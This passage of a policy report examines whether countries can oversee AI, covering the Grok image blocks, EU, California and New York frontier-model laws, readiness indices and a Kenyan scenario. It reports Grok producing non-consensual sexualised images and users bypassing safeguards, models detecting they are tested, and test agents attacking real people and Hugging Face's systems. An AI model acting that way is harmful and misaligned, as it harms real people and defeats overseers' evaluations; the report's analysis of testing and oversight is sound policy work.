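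The Philippine block stopped Grok's own website and app from working, but people could still use the version inside X, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI*. Internet providers can usually see which site a customer visits but not which feature they use there, so a country needs X's help to block only the chatbot inside X. Otherwise it has to block the whole social network. People can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

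Governments can also use blocking to censor, as critics of Kenya's AI bill already fear. On 25 June 2024, at the height of protests against a finance bill, network monitors confirmed a nationwide internet disruption in Kenya. Civil society groups condemned it as a shutdown, while telecoms companies blamed undersea cables. Kambua notes that young protesters had been using AI to make infographics and satire. The Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok at least gave public reasons and said what X had to do to have the block lifted.

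It is unclear whether the national blocks made xAI change Grok. X told the Brazilian government that on 20 January it had introduced a worldwide technical block on non-consensual images of real people. By then, three Southeast Asian countries had blocked Grok, India had sent its demands and the British regulator had opened an investigation. Brazil's joint recommendation came the same day. The combined pressure probably helped, but the timing doesn't show how much any one country contributed.

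### Checking the company's fix

The fix also seems to have been incomplete. Six Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. According to Dias, Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access before the second round.

Even the descriptions of the fix differ. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that the Philippine cybercrime centre understood that Grok would stop manipulating content altogether. The Daily Tribune describes tighter limits on prompts about real people, and X told Brazil that it had blocked non-consensual images. The last two rules would still let a user add a hat to a friend's photo, but the first would not. A regulator could have checked which description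 was right by uploading a few photographs.

Showing that a fault has been fixed is much harder than showing that it exists, because a single bad image proves the fault. If Grok still complied with 5% of such requests after a repair, a tester who tried 20 prompts would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures and might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. With 100 prompts, that chance would fall below 1%. The prompts must also vary, since X acknowledged that users got round its safeguards with requests that looked harmless. Testers should cover the website, the app and the version inside X, in the country's main languages, and repeat the test when the company updates the product.

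Some of this is difficult for reasons that are mostly not technical. Testers need photographs of people who have agreed to appear in them. They generally cannot test the worst category, sexual images of children, without special legal permission, because the test could produce illegal material.

Still, a country with little testing capacity could check a fix like this one, since two or three careful people could run 100 prompts in a few days. Because X described its fix as worldwide, one country's results would also have been useful to the others. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could have shared a set of prompts and published a joint result before restoring access to Grok.

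Brazil learned more about the fault than any of the governments that blocked Grok, but Brazilians could keep using Grok while the authorities exchanged letters with X. The Philippines stopped most access immediately and then relied heavily on a promise. A better procedure would probably combine the two approaches, with the government briefly blocking a model that has a serious fault and restoring access only after testing the model itself.

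### Comparison with the country reports

Indonesia and the Philippines acted more quickly than their UNESCO country reports would have led a reader to expect. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, although UNESCO found that it spent too little on research. In the Philippines, where UNESCO found that departments made policy separately, three agencies worked together within days. The Philippine case suggests that departments can cooperate in an emergency when one of them clearly has the power to act, even if their AI strategies remain separate.

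Communications or IT authorities led the response in Indonesia, the Philippines and India. Data protection authorities, the closest equivalent to an AI regulator in most of the twelve countries, led none of these responses. UNESCO's questionnaire covers laws on removing unlawful online content, which were the most relevant laws in these three cases. But it has no question about whether the government can order internet providers to block a service, so a country could have that power without its report mentioning it.

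India's government appears to prefer voluntary guidelines for AI, but two months after publishing such guidelines, it sent X a legal order with a three-day deadline. It could do this because Grok's images appeared on a social network, and Indian law already made social networks responsible for dealing with obscene content.

The reports were more accurate about expertise. Chile's and Namibia's reports described officials who knew too little about the technology, and UNESCO recommended AI training for officials in India. Kambua similarly writes that Kenya's regulators lack the capability to audit and monitor sophisticated AI systems. No assessed government with a country report is known to have published test results for Grok.

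### Faults that never reach the news

These cases are unrepresentative of AI failures. The images were public, so journalists and politicians could see them without help from xAI. They were also illegal in many countries, and few people would defend making them. A government that acted could expect praise at home. None of this applies to a wrong recipe for a rehydration drink given in a private conversation in Odia, or to a loan model that quietly rejects good applicants.

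The known cases are also skewed toward actions that governments publicize. Ministries announce blocks, but a regulator may settle a problem with a company by letter and never mention it. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that a country's regulators did nothing. South Africa and Chile have higher rates of AI use, at 23.1% and 22.7%, than any of the four countries here. Asking all twelve governments what they did about Grok in January 2026 would give a fairer comparison, because they all faced the same fault at the same time and the survey would also cover governments that did nothing.

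Brazil has since begun to look for problems before they become scandals. Under a 2026 decree, ANPD is monitoring providers of AI applications to see how prepared they are for new obligations and where they fall short. X (2026) drew up a compliance plan for Brazil's 2026 elections that covers Grok and the handling of AI-generated content. If ANPD publishes its findings, Brazil will have evidence about AI companies that did not depend on newspapers finding the problems first.

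## Whether national capacity could support oversight of frontier models

Anyone with a photograph could find the fault in Grok, but frontier models also carry risks that are much harder to see, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against their operators' instructions. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed largely at those risks. These laws give a good idea of the work involved in overseeing a frontier model and how much a country without such a law can learn from the places that have one.

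### What the laws require, task by task

Under all three laws, regulators rely on documents from a model's developer to learn what the model does. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to document each general-purpose model they offer in the EU and publish a summary of the material they trained it on. The duties are heavier if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, because the Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk". Most of the large American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models. The report explains which risks the developer looked for and why it considers the remaining ones acceptable.

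California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, listing, among other things, the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks too.

Developers are mostly responsible for testing their own models. Companies that sign the EU code agree to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is very similar to one that already complies or they cannot find anyone qualified. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. California requires developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their tests,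 but its law does not set up a state body to run tests.

The EU has the strongest powers to compel changes. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

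The laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, they will have 72 hours. Under the EU code, the deadline ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

California defines an incident narrowly, to cover cases such as a stolen model or a loss of control that leads to injury, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave someone in Odisha a rehydration drink recipe with the salt and sugar swapped would not qualify.

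### What reaches a deploying country

| Law | What the regulator receives | What anyone can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework, a report on each high-risk model, serious incidents | Summary of the training material, and sometimes a summary of the safety documents |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Safety framework, a report on each model, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 |
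| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework |

None of these laws gives a foreign government a right to the information the regulator receives. If criminals stole a model in February 2027 and used it to shut down a Kenyan hospital's computers, injuring patients, the developer would have to tell New York within three days and California within 15. It would have to tell Kenya only if it had also lost Kenyans' personal data.

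California's officials may pass incident reports to other parts of the state government and to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The EU is more promising because the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. A data protection authority in one of the twelve countries could ask for such an agreement now, without waiting for its country to pass an AI law.

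The public documents are still useful. A data protection authority can check the summary of training material for large collections of personal data from its own country. A health ministry can look up whether a developer lists the national language as supported, and warn hospitals if it does not. Local software firms may also benefit, since the EU entitles companies that build products on a model to technical documentation about it. A developer that has already written this documentation for European customers can easily send it to those elsewhere, though it may not have to.

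Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) of more than 80 pages that lists ways its own conclusions could be wrong. An official in Windhoek can download it as easily as one in Washington. But its chapter on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, is about catastrophic harm. Someone worried about a model giving bad medical advice in Oshiwambo would probably find little there.

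### A readiness assessment for frontier risks

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an organisation based in Beijing, comes closer than UNESCO's tool to assessing whether countries could do this work. Its researchers examined 24 countries on six dimensions:

- laws, regulators and the resources to run them
- safety research, model testing and control over deployment
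- outside checks on developers, including disclosure and incident reports
- spotting new risks and dealing with incidents
- who is responsible for what, for example when an AI agent causes harm
- international cooperation, training and public awareness

The dimensions contain 22 indicators, made up of 130 facts that a researcher can mark "yes" or "no" from public documents. For each indicator, a country receives a tier from S, the highest, down to D, based on which facts are true rather than how many. To reach tier A for incident reporting, for example, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling an actual AI incident. The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not combine the tiers into a score for each country.

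The table compares some of the results with UNESCO's questionnaire.

| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements | Coverage in UNESCO's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating AI standards | About two-thirds | Participation in standard-setting |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half | Many questions, mostly on strategies |
| Independent checks on AI systems | More than 40% | Impact assessments, if the AI strategy requires them |
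| Responding to AI incidents | About 40% | No question |
| Adversarial testing of models and systems | Under 40% | No question |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter | No question |
| Controlling or stopping deployment | About a fifth | No question |

UNESCO's questions focus on what most countries already have. A government could therefore do well on the UNESCO form and still lack the rarest arrangements, which are arguably the most needed when a model fails.

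Of the twelve countries, only India, Indonesia, South Africa and Egypt are in the sample. The researchers chose countries partly for how much information was publicly available, and 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which did substantially better than the rest. Countries such as Cambodia and Guatemala would probably do worse than the averages in the table. The results for the poorest group are also fragile because it contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The dimension that includes model testing has four indicators, so the group's result there is based on 12 judgments, and changing one would move a percentage by about eight points.

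The two tools also treat existing regulators differently. UNESCO asks about data protection law at length, whereas the World Internet Conference does not count general data protection or cybersecurity rules unless they mention AI. Kenya's 72-hour rule for data breaches would earn no credit under incident reporting. The conference does count a data protection authority's decision about a particular AI product, so Brazil's order to X would count. This seems a sensible way to credit regulators for their actions toward AI companies.

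Some indicators favour countries that make AI. A country gets credit if domestic companies publish safety tests or descriptions of who can use their models, and Namibia has no frontier developer to do this. The contributors include several model developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, along with UNESCO's office for East Asia. Because each judgment rests on a checkable fact, any industry influence is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the answers.

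The World Internet Conference also records whether a country trains civil servants in AI and funds AI governance. But it has no indicator for how many engineers a regulator employs, so it does not fill the most serious gap in the country reports.

### Testing is hard even for specialists

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much damage, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment.

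METR had much better access for a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But according to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A regulator who reads the published study can learn METR's conclusions but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

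The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Models may also suspect they are in a test. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users.

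Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new institute with a handful of staff should probably not begin with tests of this kind.

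### A new model reaches Kenya

In the Oxford Insights ranking, South Africa and Kenya are in the middle of the twelve countries. Suppose a foreign company releases a new model in January 2027 and half a million Kenyans soon use it. The model can hold a conversation and act as an agent, for example by sending emails and making payments.

On the first day, officials can read the company's safety framework and its report on the model. They can also write to hospitals, banks and ministries to ask whether they use the model. This takes no technical skill, and it shows who would be affected if something went wrong.

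A university team can then check the model's medical answers in Swahili. The UN's scientific panel on AI found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN. The team is probably better placed to find such gaps than the company or a foreign regulator, because few employees of either speak Swahili or know which medicines Kenyan pharmacies sell.

The team should also check the model's safeguards, since the panel found them easier to bypass in some languages. A company might show that its model refuses dangerous requests in English, but the model might still answer them in Luo, which about five million Kenyans speak.

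To find out, the team could write 50 requests that the model should refuse and submit each in English and in Luo. If the model complied with 2 of the English requests and 6 of the Luo ones, the difference could easily be chance. With 200 requests in each language and the same rates, it would comply with 8 and 24, a difference very unlikely to be chance. At three minutes per answer, checking the larger test would take 20 hours.

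Choosing the requests is the difficult part. If the team asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, someone has to judge whether the answer would work, and the team has to keep that answer secret. Asking for something forbidden but less dangerous is safer, such as a message that tricks people into revealing their mobile money PIN. This shows whether the safeguards fail in Luo, but not how much harm the model's most dangerous knowledge could cause. Experienced testers abroad could help design the test.

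Testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack, help build a weapon or hide its goals requires rare specialists, secure computers and often access to the model that only the developer can give. Kenya could not run these tests alone in 2027, and even a large grant would not change that quickly.

If the company is misusing Kenyans' messages, the data protection commissioner can investigate and fine it. Wrong medical advice is harder to deal with, because no Kenyan regulator has a clear power to order a correction. The health ministry could publish the test results or refuse to buy the product, and either step would have more effect if other countries did the same.

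| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's published safety documents | Alone | They are public and in English |
| Find out which institutions use the model | Alone | Officials can ask them |
| See test results that the developer withholds | Out of reach | Only the developer and its regulators or evaluators have them |
| Check medical answers in Swahili | Alone | Needs Swahili speakers, a doctor and an account |
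| Check safeguards in Swahili and Luo | With help | Needs experienced testers and careful handling of answers |
| Test for weapons knowledge, hacking ability or hidden goals | Out of reach | Needs specialists, secure computers and special access |
| Stop misuse of personal data | Alone | The commissioner can already impose fines |
| Make the company correct medical answers | With help | No clear legal power, so it depends on contracts or joint pressure |
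| Have the model retrained or withdrawn worldwide | Out of reach | The company and its home regulators decide |
| Collect and investigate local reports of harm | Alone | Needs a form and one or two people |
| Learn of serious incidents abroad | With help | Depends on foreign regulators and public databases |
| Win compensation from the developer | With help | May need a foreign court and the company's records |

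These are judgments about what Kenya's existing institutions could do if given the task, and most of it is untried. Kenya may also be able to block the service, as Indonesia did with Grok. But if the company lets people download the model, a block will not remove copies already on local computers.

Most of the oversight Kenya could do alone concerns faults that people in Kenya are best placed to notice. The tasks it could not do alone require access inside the company or knowledge that few people have anywhere. The verdicts would differ for other countries among the twelve. India's planned network of testing institutions might make some of the harder tests possible there, while Cambodia would need a data protection law before it could even stop the misuse of personal data.

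### Relying on the developer's home regulators

A country that deploys frontier models could leave their oversight to the governments of the countries that make them. A model's ability to produce instructions for making a virus more contagious is the same in Dhaka as in San Francisco, so it would be wasteful for 190 countries to each test for it. Aircraft buyers already rely in a similar way on the authority that certified the design.

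Aviation authorities have long had agreements to recognise each other's certificates and share information about faults. Nothing comparable exists for AI, which weakens the comparison with aircraft. A deploying country would rely on reports that it has no right to read. It would also rely on several very different governments, since many of the cheapest models come from China, and the large Chinese developers had not signed the EU code by January 2026.

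The rules in a developer's home country can also change without foreign users having a say. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. If Congress passed something like it, the documents that foreign officials now read because of SB 53 might improve, get worse or disappear.

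Home regulators also have little reason to test a model in Khmer or Wolof. Relying on them to test for dangerous capabilities is still reasonable, mainly because most of the twelve countries would otherwise have no testing at all. The policy would be safer if deploying countries asked for something in return, starting with confidential copies of incident reports that concern their own residents.

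### Pooling tests and warnings

Countries can share the work of overseeing frontier models. The need for this became clearer in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concludes that a local failure could spread across national borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

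UNESCO's contribution is the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities. UNESCO announced it at a forum in Bangkok in June 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. A January 2026 update to BABL AI's *UNESCO announces new AI project* (2023) dates the announcement of the network's creation to December 2025, perhaps because the formal steps came later. Membership is still growing, and officials in Gabon attended an information session about joining in March 2026, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026).

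SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* reports that members can exchange practices and gain a formal channel to other countries' regulators. This could help a great deal in a case like Grok. If the Indonesian ministry had known whom to call in Brasília, it could have asked for the Brazilian test results before restoring access. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the network tests models, and a country that joins without testers of its own will have little to share.

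The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is closer to a testing body. Its members have jointly tested agents, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated testing. Kenya is a member and should bring the harder tests in the table to the network.

Language tests may be better suited to a regional group than to a single country. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. If each country lent two people, the six could write one set of questions, run it on every major model and repeat it after each update. Working alone with two people, Kenya could probably keep up with only one or two models.

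National regulators would still have to use the results. A Tanzanian court might not accept a test run in Nairobi, and a company might give information to one government on condition that it not be shared with others. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint tests, then gradually explore recognising each other's results. This may be slow. By the Conference's own figures, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for notifying one another of risks and holding joint exercises, although more than half take a stable part in international AI bodies.

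Poorer countries also have reason to worry that the richest members will choose what the pool tests. A poorer country will have more influence if it contributes something the others lack, such as a well-made test set in a language that no developer has covered.

### Using contracts and market access

A government without a testing laboratory can still refuse to buy a model until the developer answers its questions, or threaten to keep a service out of the country. A contract is probably the easiest place to begin, because a ministry can ask for test results in the national language, notice of major updates and a named person who will respond to faults. The World Internet Conference also recommends that governments consider developers' safety commitments and verification records when they buy.

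A country's threat to shut out an AI company carries less weight if its market is small. If 2% of Kenya's roughly 3 million users of generative AI each paid one company $20 a month, the company would earn $14.4 million a year, or 0.07% of a $20 billion revenue. It might well leave rather than pay for a special Kenyan version. The same calculation for India's 170 million users gives $816 million, or about 4%, so India can ask for considerably more. A country that threatens to shut out a popular service also has to consider the people who rely on it for their work.

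Small countries are better off asking developers for things that take little effort. A developer may refuse to retrain a model for Namibia but still agree to forward an incident report or answer an email within a week. Agreeing is also easier if ten countries ask for the same thing in the same form.

A government can bargain harder if it has an alternative. The UN panel's November brief on capacity describes three routes: using existing AI systems, adapting openly available models or building new ones. The panel finds that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also points to single-task systems, which have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

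These alternatives are easier to oversee in some ways. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model can test it as thoroughly as it likes, prevent unexpected changes and correct it without asking a foreign company. A system that only identifies crop diseases can also fail in fewer ways than a general chatbot. But if the ministry adapts an open model, it takes over much of the developer's responsibility. Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, so the ministry would need to test them again in every language it serves. People can also keep using the foreign chatbot on their phones, whatever the ministry buys.

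### Putting basic regulation first

Some of the twelve countries lack more basic things than a plan for frontier models. Where a government is still drafting its data protection law, a unit to oversee frontier models could take the few specialists the new data protection authority will need. Many AI harms also involve ordinary fraud, bad products or unfair decisions, which consumer and data protection laws can address regardless of the model involved. On this view, a country should build working regulators first and then extend their powers to AI.

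The weakness of this argument is that oversight may come too late. In its July 2026 report, the UN panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). People in all twelve countries can already use foreign models, and a data protection authority can take years to open its first case. Chile's new law, for instance, gave organisations two years to prepare.

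The panel recommends that countries pursue both development and safety by building local expertise and language resources while making sure that frontier models have effective guardrails before and during deployment. This is reasonable advice, but a government with four available specialists still has to decide which work they should do first.

Governments could favor work that supports both frontier model oversight and ordinary regulation. A complaints office for digital services can take reports about both loan apps and chatbots if its form includes a question about AI. A regulator that learns to demand records from banks will know how to demand them from AI developers. By contrast, a laboratory for testing biological risks would be useless to the rest of the government and would compete with much better ones abroad.

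Test questions in the national language are another example. The panel finds that, of all investments in AI capacity, data and their governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least money. A set of questions about medicines, written and marked by local doctors, can be used to test both this year's models and next year's, whether they are cheap local systems or frontier ones. Cambodia could have a hundred such questions ready in Khmer long before its parliament passes a data protection law.
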